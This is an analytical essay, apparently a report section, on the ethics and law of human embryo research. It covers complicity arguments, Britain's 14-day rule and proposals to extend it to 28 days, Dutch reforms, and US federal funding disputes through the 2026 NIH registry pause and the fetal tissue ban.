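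Outka admits that this stretches the principle almost too far. A frozen embryo will die because someone decides to discard it, not because it is already dying. A researcher who receives it could in principle keep it frozen or find a woman willing to carry it. Some couples may also decide to discard their embryos only because they must make that decision before donating them to research, and might otherwise have given them to another couple. The law can put embryos at risk too. Sowbarnika (2025) recounts that Britain set a five-year storage limit in 1990, which by 1996 had affected more than 3,000 embryos and forced clinics to decide what to do with those that nobody had claimed.

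Outka's other condition is even less clearly met, because no particular patient dies if a researcher leaves an embryo alone. In *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, a comment to the US National Institutes of Health, Kheriaty and the law professor Carter Snead say that as of April 2026 no treatment made from embryonic stem cells had full approval anywhere in the world. Research can still save lives indirectly by showing how a disease works, but the chance that destroying any one embryo will save someone is small.

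Richard Doerflinger, who defends the Catholic position, makes a simpler objection. He argues that we may not use a person's body for parts just because she is about to die, and surgeons may not take a dying patient's heart while she is still alive. Since nearly everyone accepts this for adults, the claim that nothing is lost by using embryos that will be destroyed anyway is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks an embryo is a full person. It is much more persuasive to those who think an embryo has some lesser value, because that value will be lost either way and research at least produces some benefit.

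Many patients seem to reason this way. In a 2017 survey of 188 British IVF patients reported by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 58% would rather donate embryos to research than let clinics discard them, and only 6% preferred disposal. In a separate study, couples were most troubled when good-quality embryos went to research, because those might have become babies.

### Embryos made for research

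Many people who accept research on surplus embryos oppose creating embryos for research. The columnist Charles Krauthammer was one of them. In his statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, he denied that an embryo is a person from conception, but he called the rule against creating embryos solely for experiments "a serious moral barrier".

People who hold this position usually give two reasons. The first is that a fertility doctor makes each embryo as a possible child, whereas a researcher makes it as a tool. The second is that the doctor foresees but does not intend the death of some embryos, while the researcher plans from the start to destroy hers. Many people accept a similar distinction in war, where they judge a pilot who aims at civilians more harshly than one who bombs a factory knowing that civilians will die.

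Both reasons are weaker than they look. Clinics offer patients the option of discarding embryos and carry out the disposal themselves, so they do more than foresee it. As for the embryo's chance of becoming a child, if researchers held a lottery and gave a few of the embryos they made to infertile couples, every embryo would have a chance of being born. People who oppose making embryos for research would presumably still object.

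Sandel argues that if it is wrong to make and sacrifice embryos to cure disease, it is hard to see why doing so to treat infertility is right. He infers that the practices are either all acceptable or all wrong, and he would allow them all. George and Lee also reject a moral distinction between the practices, but they oppose any deliberate discarding of embryos, including by fertility clinics. Doerflinger adds that a rule allowing research only on surplus embryos would be easy to evade, since a clinic could make a few more than each couple needed.

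The distinction between using surplus embryos and making embryos for research can rest on the conduct of the people involved but not on the embryo's status, because two embryos may be identical except for the reason someone made them. In Outka's view, a scientist who uses a surplus embryo responds to a situation she did not create and may regret, while a scientist who makes an embryo to destroy it creates the situation herself. That difference is real, but it seems too small to outweigh a large medical benefit unless the embryo already matters a great deal.

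Another reason for caution is the risk to women who provide the eggs needed to make embryos. Between 3% and 10% of egg collections at IVF clinics involve a moderate or severe reaction to the hormones, which in rare cases is fatal. The New Atlantis cites a survey of 230 women who were each paid $8,000 for their eggs, only 2% of whom would have provided them unpaid, and argues that poor women would bear most of the risk. This is a good argument for strict rules on collecting and paying for eggs, but it would not apply to a scientist who used spare eggs from fertility treatment.

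### Using cells that someone else took

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the person who takes the embryo apart acts wrongly. To condemn a scientist who orders cells from an existing line, one must also show that she is complicit, meaning that she shares in a wrong done by others. Someone can benefit from a wrong without being complicit in it, as when a surgeon transplants a murder victim's heart. Some ethicists therefore hold that a scientist is not responsible for an embryo's destruction if her research plans had no effect on whether it was destroyed.

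But laboratories often create stem-cell lines because they expect other scientists to want them, so orders may together cause embryos to be destroyed even if no single order does. Suppose that a cell bank destroys one embryo to make a new line for every 500 orders it receives. Each order then accounts, on average, for one five-hundredth of an embryo destroyed. Someone who gives embryos a modest value can reasonably ignore so small a share. Someone who thinks that each embryo is a person has more reason to worry, just as she would refuse to buy a product if every 500 sales led to a killing.

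In 2001 the US Conference of Catholic Bishops warned that if the research produced treatments, people would want many thousands of new stem-cell lines. That prediction was speculative, because the research might equally have taught scientists how to get similar cells without embryos. The same reasoning would also count against work on adult and animal stem cells, which opponents of embryo research support, because that work could increase interest in embryonic cells too.

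If the concern is that using stem-cell lines encourages scientists to destroy more embryos, a government can allow or fund research only on lines that existed before a fixed date, since later demand cannot have caused their creation. The United States and Germany both tried this. The reasoning holds only while scientists believe that the date will not move, because otherwise they have a reason to make new lines and wait for them to become eligible.

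Doerflinger thinks separating the use of the cells from their derivation is little more than a "bookkeeping exercise". He contrasts embryonic cells with tissue from aborted fetuses, which a researcher can use without supporting abortion, because the woman made her decision for other reasons and the fetus is already dead. With embryos, taking the cells kills the embryo, and the researchers' needs determine how it is done.

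A person may also be complicit in a wrong without causing it. Imagine a country where the law allows people to kill members of one ethnic group, and where laboratories can obtain the victims' tissue. A scientist who accepted the tissue would seem to acquiesce in the killings even if her refusal would save nobody. The surgeon who transplants the murder victim's heart does not seem to acquiesce in the same way, because the murder is illegal and nearly everyone condemns it. For someone who believes that embryos are persons, using embryonic stem cells looks more like accepting the tissue than transplanting the heart. She might still decide that a good enough purpose outweighs her association with the killing, since she would not be doing it herself.

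George and Lee extend the same reasoning to taxpayers, arguing that when a government funds the destruction of embryos, it forces every citizen to take part. A citizen who tolerates a practice may therefore still refuse to pay for it.

### What people still dispute

George and Sandel agree on most of the embryology but disagree about whether every human organism has a right to life, so more biological evidence is unlikely to change either man's mind. People who think an embryo has some worth, but less than a person, disagree among themselves about which purposes justify destroying it. Religious traditions also differ. Many Christians believe an embryo deserves protection from the moment of conception, Jewish tradition gives special importance to the fortieth day, and many Muslim scholars believe the soul arrives between day 40 and day 120.

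Judges have had to decide cases about embryos despite the moral disagreement. The Library of Congress (2018) reports that a Chinese appeals court gave a dead couple's frozen embryos to the couple's parents. The court called the embryos a "transitional existence" with a higher moral status than lifeless objects. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Are Embryos Property or People?*, the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled in February 2024 that embryos a hospital patient had dropped on the floor were "extrauterine children". It let the families sue under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a minor.

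Legislators could not wait for philosophers to agree about what an embryo is, because without a law the research would have continued wherever someone would pay for it. They also did not need that agreement to settle on a policy. In 2002 a majority of Bush's Council recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. George supported it because he thought the embryos were human beings with a right to life. Krauthammer did not share that view, but he feared what scientists would do next. Dresser wanted time to find out whether surplus embryos would be enough.

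## A limit in days: the Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

In 1984 a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists be allowed to study a human embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this law in 1990. Hardly anyone would arrive at 14 days from their view of what an embryo is, yet the limit has lasted for 36 years.

### From an American board to a British committee

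The 14-day limit first appeared in the United States. In 1979 an Ethics Advisory Board, which the federal health department had set up to review research on IVF embryos, endorsed the research in principle, provided that nobody kept an embryo alive past 14 days, when implantation in the womb is normally complete. The board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis et al., 2021). But its charter expired before it had approved any project, as Kheriaty recounts, and no administration revived the board. Because federal rules still required the board's consent, embryo research could not receive federal money until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993.

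The British government appointed the committee in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. Warnock's fifteen colleagues included the obstetrician Malcolm Macnaughton, the theologian Anthony Dyson, the barrister Scott Baker, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, who taught the others much of the embryology they needed.

Marshall and two other committee members rejected all experiments on embryos. Dyson, Baker and two more would have allowed experiments on surplus embryos but opposed making embryos for research, so the committee recommended allowing the practice by only nine votes to seven. It printed the dissents with its report. The majority wanted Parliament to make unlicensed research on embryos a crime and to create an independent authority, with many lay members, to issue the licences.

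### Why a number, and why 14

The committee declined to say when a person begins. Its members thought the question mixed facts with moral judgements, so they went straight to how people should treat an embryo. They also admitted that development is continuous and that there is no single biological stage at which research has to stop. But they held that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". This reason supports having an exact limit but doesn't favour any particular one.

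Warnock wanted a number because officials could enforce it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". If Parliament had instead told scientists to stop once an embryo became an individual, biologists, priests and prosecutors would have interpreted the law differently, and a scientist could not have known in advance whether she was committing a crime.

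The choice of 14 days had more to do with embryology. The primitive streak appears at about that time, and scientists can see it in the dish. It appears just before the nervous system starts to form, so an embryo younger than 14 days cannot feel pain. The embryo also seems unable to split into twins after that point, and some philosophers doubt that an embryo that can still split is a single individual. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested to the committee a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the Medical Research Council had preferred the end of implantation.

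BioEdge reports that Warnock freely called the 14-day limit arbitrary, while Matthews and colleagues insist that it was not. Both descriptions are fair, because thirteen or fifteen days would have worked almost as well, but three or forty would not.

### A law that no moral theory implies

Someone who thinks a zygote has a right to life would set the limit at zero days. A consequentialist who cares only about pleasure and suffering would set it many weeks later, when a fetus might begin to feel. A gradualist could accept 14 days but would struggle to explain what is wrong with 16. Warnock still thought the law could be right, because she distinguished what a person should conclude about embryos from what a society should enforce on everyone. She regarded the law as a minimum standard for a tolerable society that left people free to hold themselves to stricter rules.

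Her position is easiest to defend by comparing it with the alternatives. In 1984 Britain had no law on embryo research. An opponent who insisted on a limit of zero days risked leaving the research unregulated, and a scientist who refused any limit risked a public backlash and a complete ban. Each had a reason to prefer 14 days to the outcome they feared, though neither thought it the best rule. Such a law is justified because people who disagree can accept it. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour can be reasonable in the same way, although the number doesn't come from any moral theory.

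A person who believes embryos are people could still vote for a law that lets scientists kill them in their first two weeks, because voting to limit a wrong is different from approving of it. Pope John Paul II later said of abortion that a legislator who could not win a ban might vote for a restrictive law in place of a more permissive one. But this argument only persuades people who expect to lose. An opponent who thought Parliament would ban the research had no reason to settle for 14 days, and in 1985 a ban was a realistic hope.

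### The attempt to ban the research

Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative minister, introduced a bill to stop anyone creating or keeping an IVF embryo except to help a particular woman have a child. It would have ended embryo research in Britain. In February 1985 the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. The bill ran out of time because the House sets aside only a few hours for bills that do not come from the government, and Powell's opponents used up those hours with procedural manoeuvres.

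Five years later the House voted the other way. The government's bill offered members two versions of the main clause, one that banned embryo research and one that allowed it under licence on embryos up to 14 days old, and party leaders allowed a free vote. On 23 April 1990 members voted to allow research by 364 to 193.

Scientists and patients had campaigned hard in the meantime, and they could now point to a medical use for the research. Four days before the vote, Alan Handyside and his colleagues in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease. Some scientists had also begun to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first 14 days, and opponents accused them of adopting the word to win votes. The complaint has some force, since no new finding in embryology called for the word. The 14-day limit helped the scientists in a more respectable way,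 by letting uneasy members of Parliament vote for the research without also approving whatever scientists might want to do next.

### How the regulator applies the limit

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the Authority and requires that they make up fewer than half of its other members. A research licence lasts for three years at most, so researchers must seek approval again for any longer project. The Authority also publishes a list of the research it has licensed.

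Under the Act, day one is the day someone starts to create the embryo, usually by mixing eggs and sperm, and time the embryo spends frozen does not count. The Act also treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whether or not anyone can see it. A scientist therefore cannot defend keeping an embryo to day 15 by arguing that it developed slowly. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know only when the embryo was made, when the experiment ended and how long the embryo was frozen.

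Parliament has widened the purposes of embryo research but kept the 14-day limit. The 1990 Act listed five purposes, all connected with reproduction or inherited disease. After James Thomson's team grew embryonic stem cells in 1998, ministers asked Parliament to add three more: studying how embryos develop, learning about serious diseases and working on treatments for them. The Commons agreed by 366 votes to 174 in December 2000. Ministers could add purposes through regulations approved by each House, but extending the limit would have required a new Act. Stem-cell scientists did not need an extension, since they take their cells at about day five.

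### What makes a line bright

Four properties helped the limit to work. People must be able to count to a limit, or they will argue about what it means. Outsiders must be able to check compliance, or the public has to take the scientists' word for it. The limit should fall at an event that people have some moral reason to care about, or nobody can explain why it shouldn't be extended by a day, and then by another. It must also leave useful work on the permitted side, or scientists have no reason to support it.

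| Possible limit | Can people count to it? | Can an inspector check it? | Moral significance | Useful work it allowed in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | Yes | Yes | Great, for those who think a person begins then | None on living embryos |
| Start of implantation, at about day six | Only by fixing a date, since there is no womb in a dish | Yes, from the dates | Slight | Most of what laboratories could do |
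| Day 14 | Yes | Yes, from the dates or through a microscope | Moderate: the body plan begins and twinning ends | Everything laboratories could do |
| First ability to feel | No | No | Great, for nearly everyone | Everything laboratories could do |
| No fixed limit, with a committee judging each project | No | Only that the committee gave its approval | Depends on the committee | Whatever the committee allowed |

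A limit set at the ability to feel has the widest moral appeal of any in the table, but nobody could enforce it. A limit at fertilisation is easy to enforce but would have ended the research. The 14-day limit ranks first in only some of the columns but has no serious failing in any.

Matthews and colleagues point out that if a limit is based on an event, scientists must also be able to see that event without disturbing the experiment, or they may pass the limit by accident. Some countries use the date, some use the primitive streak, and others, including Britain, use both.

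### A limit that nobody could reach

The 14-day limit stopped no experiments for its first 25 years. When the two committees proposed it, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only five or six days. Matthews and colleagues conclude that supporters of the research lost little by accepting the rule, while opponents gave up their hope of a complete ban. However, scientists also accepted licences, inspections and the threat of prison, all of which applied from the start.

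In 2016, one team in the United States and another in Britain reported that they had grown embryos almost to the 14-day limit and then stopped. The law required the British team to stop, but American scientists with private money may legally study embryos past day 14. The American team's decision to stop is therefore better evidence of the rule's strength than the decades in which nobody could have broken it.

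As of 2021, scientists still appeared to respect the limit regardless of their own country's law. But Matthews and colleagues note that the United States, China and India had no national body overseeing all embryo research, so a breach in one of those countries might have been hard to detect.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that scientists now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, whereas previously they could not have kept them alive that long. It is still uncertain how much research the rule prevents, because nobody knows how long those embryos would have kept developing normally without a womb.

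### Proposals for 28 days

The calls for change came at once. In the same volume of *Nature* as the American team's results, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues asked for a review of the limit.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow where no law applies, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and suggested that, where the public and the law supported longer experiments, a specialist committee could judge each one. HDBI's *Public dialogue on early human embryo research* describes this as a recommendation for "meaningful public engagement". For laboratories in countries without a legal limit, the change also replaced a fixed number of days with a judgement that outsiders would find much harder to check.

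The most detailed argument for a new limit is in the Health Council of the Netherlands' *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023). The Council, which advises the Dutch government, held that an embryo deserves more protection as it develops, but that a strong enough research interest can outweigh this. It looked for a moment after which no research interest could plausibly outweigh the embryo's protection. The only clear example it found was the start of awareness and pain, which comes much later. The Council saw some moral significance in the end of twinning, the start of blood circulation and the first brain activity, but thought none of them settled where the legal limit should be.

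The Council chose 28 days so that scientists could study the third and fourth weeks of development, when the organs begin to form and some heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida arise. Scientists know almost nothing about human development in those weeks. From day 28 they can study tissue from abortions, which is often damaged but reduces the need for older embryos. The Council also thought the public would want a clear legal limit, and it would have kept the requirement that a national committee review every project in advance.

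In Britain, the HFEA recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. In 2025, an international group of experts published a road map in *Nature* for reaching the same limit.

A 28-day limit is as easy to count as a 14-day one and would allow more useful work, but it is a weaker bright line because it marks no event of the kind that made 14 days defensible. If anything, the start of the embryo's heartbeat at about day 22 is a moral argument against it. The Dutch limit is set at the point where scientists currently stop needing embryos, so a new need would be a reason to move it again. The Council accepts this and expects that people may reopen the question if the limit is "again found to restrict scientific developments" of great medical promise.

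No change is close in the Netherlands. BioNews' *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* reports that the government wants a public dialogue first, probably in 2027, and will respond to the Council only after that.

Dutch legislators have meanwhile lifted a different restriction. Since 2002 the Embryo Act had forbidden scientists to make embryos for research. The government of the day called the ban temporary, but it lasted 24 years. *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 38 to 35 to end it on 10 November 2026. Scientists wanted the change because surplus embryos are already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation, according to *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (Infobae, 2026). They must still stop growing embryos at 14 days, and nobody may place the embryos in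 a womb.

In a letter to senators, the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), the health minister explained that the new law also limits research on these embryos to infertility, assisted reproduction, inherited or congenital disorders, and transplant medicine. The national committee must refuse any project that could get its results in a less invasive way.

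Ilse Bezaan, a senator from the far-right PVV, warned of "a sliding scale". The vote partly supports her warning, since it removed one of the Act's restrictions. But that restriction had lasted 24 years, and the legislators who removed it left the 14-day limit unchanged.

### What the public thinks

In a dialogue published in October 2023, the research company Hopkins Van Mil tried to find out what people in Britain think once they have had time to learn about the subject. It brought 70 members of the public together with scientists, ethicists and policymakers for a series of workshops. Many of the public participants supported some extension of the limit, according to BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*. They hoped a longer limit would make IVF more successful, prevent repeated miscarriages and help doctors understand serious diseases.

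The result is encouraging for scientists who want a longer limit, but 70 people cannot show how opinion divides across a country. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme in a field that would benefit from an extension, also paid for part of the dialogue. A large survey could measure opinion more precisely, but respondents don't usually get weeks to prepare, and many would never have heard of the primitive streak.

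The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has organised a larger exercise as part of its own review of the rule. The Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes plans for conversations with about 200 people, many from groups that medical researchers often overlook, and a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people chosen to reflect the British population. Each summit member received £540. The organisers held no vote because they wanted to learn what people valued and why.

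Only hints of the results are public. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' minutes, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), record that similar values emerged from the conversations and the summit. The dialogue's advisers asked whether participants had changed their minds during the process. They also wanted the report to include people who favoured a lower limit or none, so evidently not everyone was moving towards 28 days.

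The Nuffield Council on Bioethics first planned to publish its final report in mid-2026, then postponed it to the autumn. The report had apparently not appeared by 3 December, when the Council updated its web page *Public dialogue* (2026), where it still asks whether it is time to revisit the rule. The Council says it will set out the options for the government without campaigning for any of them.

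### Whether the limit was a promise

Some critics fear that the 14-day rule was only a promise that scientists would keep until it became inconvenient. The timing supports them. Hardly anyone in the field pressed for a longer limit while it was out of reach, and calls for change grew as soon as two teams approached it, even though the primitive streak still appears at about day 14 and twinning still ends by then. Matthews and colleagues report the worry that if scientists abandon the limit now that only policy stands in their way, the public will conclude that they cannot be trusted to respect a compromise. Scientists also still have much to learn within the limit, since they have only recently been able to study the second week.

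Defenders of a longer limit can reply that nobody has yet properly weighed the medical research that the 14-day rule prevents. In 1984 Warnock's committee could not seriously compare respect for a three-week embryo with the medical value of studying one, because no laboratory could grow one. If the rule was a balance between competing interests, people may reasonably revise it when one of those interests grows. Its defenders are also seeking the change openly. Asking Parliament to amend the Act does not break faith with the public in the way that secretly growing an embryo to day 15 would.

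Openness is necessary, but it may not be enough. The strictest opponents never accepted the bargain, having voted against the research in 1990 and lost. The people with the best claim to a promise are those who were uneasy about the research but agreed to it on the understanding that it would stop at two weeks. They can fairly ask for a reason to extend the limit other than that the experiments have become possible, and one that would have persuaded them in 1990 if embryos could already have survived that long. Preventing heart defects might be such a reason.

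So far scientists have behaved better than the critics feared. Ten years after the limit began to constrain research, neither Britain nor the Netherlands has changed it. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the British team that stopped its experiment in 2016, had as much to gain from a change as anyone, but she joined Warnock in arguing that the limit should stay until there had been more rigorous debate. Restraint will be harder if someone shows that embryos can develop normally into the third week.

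The British Act made the dispute worse by setting no date for reviewing the limit and no conditions for changing it. Supporters of an extension are in effect asking people to treat a permanent limit as a moratorium. Dutch law, by contrast, requires the government to evaluate the Embryo Act at regular intervals, and the proposal for 28 days came from the third evaluation, in 2021. People who accepted the Dutch limit in 2002 could therefore expect it to be reconsidered.

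## Limits on money and cut-off dates: the United States and Germany

Britain's 14-day rule applies to all scientists, whether their funding is public or private. The United States has no such national law. In most states, scientists with private funding may create and destroy human embryos (Louisiana and South Dakota are among the exceptions), and the national dispute has been over whether taxpayers should pay for this research. Germany made it a crime to destroy embryos for research, but it lets its scientists import stem cells that foreign laboratories took from embryos before a fixed date.

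### Congress withdraws the money

In 1993 Congress ended the long freeze on federal money for embryo research, and President Clinton asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to draw up rules for spending it. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended funding embryo research. Clinton accepted most of its advice but refused to pay for embryos made solely for research. Kheriaty recounts that NIH was still preparing to award grants when Republicans won control of Congress. In 1996 Congress added a condition to the yearly bill that funds the health department.

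The condition is called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, after two Republican congressmen. Its first clause forbids NIH to fund "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes", as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. The second forbids funding research in which scientists destroy or discard an embryo, or knowingly expose it to more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. Congress later widened the definition of an embryo to include clones, presumably because of Dolly the sheep, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*.

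The amendment lapses each year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has always done so, whichever party was in control. A member who wants to remove it has to try to do so in a bill that also funds cancer research and public health.

### Separating the cells from the embryo

PBS's *The Politics of Stem Cells* describes how James Thomson had to use private money to grow the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, because the amendment had left all such work to the private sector. NIH wanted to fund the scientists who would build on his discovery. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that the amendment protects embryos, which it defines as organisms, and that a stem cell is not an organism. NIH could therefore pay for research on the cells as long as someone else had paid for the work that destroyed the embryo.

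Few people found this distinction ethically convincing. CNN's *Stem Cells Fast Facts* (2026) reports that Clinton's bioethics commission endorsed federal funding later that year. The commission thought the difference between deriving the cells and using them should not decide what the government funded, and it wanted NIH to pay for both. Rabb's reading had the practical advantage that NIH could act on it without a new law. NIH issued guidelines in 2000, but George W. Bush became president before NIH had funded any research under them.

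### President Bush's cut-off date

Bush announced his own rule in a televised speech on 9 August 2001. He accepted Rabb's reading of the law but added a cut-off date, so NIH could fund research only on lines that scientists had begun to make before the speech. For those lines, he said, "the life and death decision has already been made". The lines also had to come from surplus embryos whose donors had given informed consent and received no payment.

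Bush's policy released the first federal money for embryonic stem-cell research, although his critics often called it a ban. *Background and Legal Issues Related to Stem Cell Research* (Shimabukuro, 2007) reports that the administration said "more than 60" cell lines qualified for funding. The list later grew to 78, but only 21 proved usable. Some of the others failed to grow, and some owners would not or could not share theirs. Scientists had also grown the early lines on layers of mouse cells, which made doctors wary of putting products made from them into patients.

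By July 2007, according to Kheriaty, the administration had allocated more than $3.7 billion to the stem-cell research it permitted, including $170 million, or less than 5%, for embryonic lines. The rule also complicated privately funded work on newer lines. Scientists could not examine ineligible cells under a microscope bought with a federal grant, so some universities duplicated their equipment and kept separate accounts.

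Congress twice voted to remove the cut-off date. In 2006 both houses passed a bill to fund research on lines from surplus embryos, regardless of when scientists had made the lines, and Bush stopped it with the first veto of his presidency. *Stem Cell Research* (Johnson and Williams, 2008) records that the House passed a similar bill in January 2007, six days after its introduction with 211 co-sponsors. Bush vetoed that year's bill too. Supporters of the research never had the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override him.

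### California pays instead

In November 2004, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and gave priority to work that the federal government would not fund. Spread over ten years, this came to $300 million a year, roughly ten times what NIH was spending on embryonic lines, although the state also used the money for buildings and for other kinds of stem cell. Opponents' lawsuits held up most of the borrowing until 2007.

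In 2020 voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion. The state agency that spends the money now pays for clinical trials as well as laboratory research. For example, Lineage Cell Therapeutics (2026) reports that an agency grant supports part of a trial of a Huntington's disease treatment made from pluripotent cells.

Private donors funded work on new lines sooner than the government did. In 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced that it had made 17 new lines without federal money, and it offered them to other scientists. That was nearly as many as ever became available from the president's list.

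### The reversal of 2009 and a lawsuit about grammar

President Obama revoked Bush's rule on 9 March 2009. NIH then issued guidelines that let scientists use federal money to study a stem-cell line of any age if it came from a surplus embryo and the donors had properly consented. NIH listed the approved lines in a public registry. It still could not pay anyone to destroy an embryo, and it chose not to fund work on lines from embryos made for research, because Americans disagreed too much about making embryos for that purpose.

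In August 2009 opponents of the guidelines sued. Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet* (2012) lists among the plaintiffs an agency that arranges the adoption of frozen embryos, two couples who wanted to use it, and two scientists who worked on adult stem cells. Only the scientists could show that the guidelines harmed them, since they now had to compete for grants with researchers who used embryonic cells. The case, *Sherley v. Sebelius*, is named after one of the scientists, James Sherley, and Obama's health secretary.

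On 23 August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered NIH to stop funding the research. He held that taking the cells from an embryo is part of any research that uses them, so the amendment forbade funding either. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said the agency had to deny yearly renewals for grants worth more than $50 million, according to The Scientist's *Stem cell ruling lamented, appealed*. Lamberth's order was stricter than Bush's rule because it stopped funding even for the 21 old lines. An appeals court suspended the order after 17 days.

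In April 2011 the same court cancelled the order by two votes to one. The majority and dissenting opinions, by judges Ginsburg and Henderson (2011), differ over how to read Congress's ban on funding research in which embryos "are destroyed". Ginsburg thought the present tense suggested that the ban did not extend to embryos destroyed years earlier. He found the wording ambiguous and NIH's reading reasonable. He also noted that Congress had renewed the amendment year after year, knowing that NIH funded research on the cells. Henderson accused him of "linguistic jujitsu" and argued that research includes every step of a project, starting with getting the cells.

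Ginsburg's reading seems the better one, although Henderson's is closer to what many of the amendment's supporters wanted. Congress wrote the amendment before anyone had grown a human embryonic stem cell, so its members could not have had any intention about stem-cell lines in particular, and they then renewed it for more than a decade without addressing them. The government also won the later stages of the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in January 2013.

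The courts had allowed NIH to fund the research but had not required it to, so a later administration could still reverse Obama's policy. The Congressional Research Service noted that writing the policy into law would have prevented this, but bills to do so had failed.

### The pause of 2026

On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new lines for the registry. Its notice (NIH, 2026) says 503 approved lines remain available for federally funded research, more than 200 of them with mutations linked to diseases. It explains that applications to register lines had declined, that the last approval was in December 2023, and that NIH's spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019 while spending on induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells kept rising. NIH asked scientists and the public which research still needs embryonic cells, and took comments until 24 April.

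This is a moratorium, since NIH presents it as a halt during a review. But the notice sets no end date for the review and no conditions for lifting the halt. In practice it restores a cut-off date, with 503 permitted lines compared with 21 under Bush. Laboratories can still use federal money to work with the registered lines, but not with a new line they make, even if it is better.

The ISSCR, the international society of stem-cell scientists, asked NIH to lift the pause. It argued that scientists still use embryonic cells as the standard for testing iPS cells, and that treatments made from embryonic cells have reached late-stage trials for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes. Universities and medical colleges also wanted NIH to accept new lines, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) and the AAMC, which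 represents the colleges.

In a separate statement, written after members of Congress urged President Trump to end all funding, the ISSCR claimed that ending it "would not save a single embryo from destruction". That is true of embryos that scientists have already used, and mostly true of surplus embryos that clinics will discard anyway, but less clearly true of embryos used to make new lines. If NIH will fund research on lines that nobody has made yet, laboratories have a reason to make them, and some of the embryos they use might otherwise have stayed frozen or gone to another couple. The society's argument is therefore stronger against ending funding for the 503 lines than against the pause.

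FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, was more moderate. It agreed that the existing lines are good enough for checking the quality of new iPS cells, but not that iPS cells can do everything embryonic stem cells can. It wanted NIH to reopen the registry but require applicants to explain why no existing line would do. It also noted that earlier federal limits were part of why scientists had moved to iPS cells. The decline in demand that NIH reported is therefore partly a result of those limits and not an independent reason for more of them.

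Supporters of the pause want NIH to go further. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026), writing with three other Catholic organisations, asked the agency to stop funding all research on embryonic cells. It called separating the use of the cells from their derivation an unethical "work around" of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment and compared it to receiving stolen goods. The law punishes people who buy stolen goods largely to discourage future thefts, and a fixed cut-off date already discourages the future destruction of embryos. The Center's objection to research on lines created before that date therefore depends on its other claim, that a government which pays for the research condones the killing.

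Louttit (2026) makes a different argument in *Public Comment*, written for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group. He fears that many Americans would refuse a treatment made from embryos, as some refused COVID-19 vaccines because of their links to cells from aborted fetuses. He approvingly quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, who wants the products of science to be "ethically acceptable to everybody". Few products could meet that standard, because some people object to every drug tested on animals, and NIH pays for a great deal of animal research. Patients who refuse a treatment are also no worse off when others can have it, unless scientists developed it instead of one those patients would have accepted.

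NIH had apparently not announced a decision by 18 November 2026. On that date, the ISSCR's policy news listed nothing on the subject later than the ISSCR's submission in April.

### Fetal tissue

NIH was much more decisive about fetal tissue. On 22 January 2026, the day before the pause, it stopped supporting research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Scientists may still use tissue from miscarriages and cell lines that others made from fetal cells years ago, so this rule also separates taking new material from using old cells. The Associated Press article *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* counts only 77 affected projects in 2024, at an agency with a $47 billion budget.

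The government's stated reasons have changed. When the first Trump administration restricted research using aborted fetal tissue in 2019, it spoke of the dignity of human life, whereas in 2026 NIH mainly cited falling use and better alternatives, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*. A scientist cited by Scientific American explains that NIH was supporting fewer such projects because of the earlier restrictions. Bhattacharya has also been open about the moral reason, calling the use of the tissue "morally abhorrent", according to Ertelt (2026), in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*.

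Ertelt, who writes for an anti-abortion news site, also reports that the Department of War adopted the same rule on 20 October. The department's memorandum expires after two years, so officials will have to renew the policy in 2028 or let it lapse, whereas NIH's pause on stem-cell lines has no expiry date.

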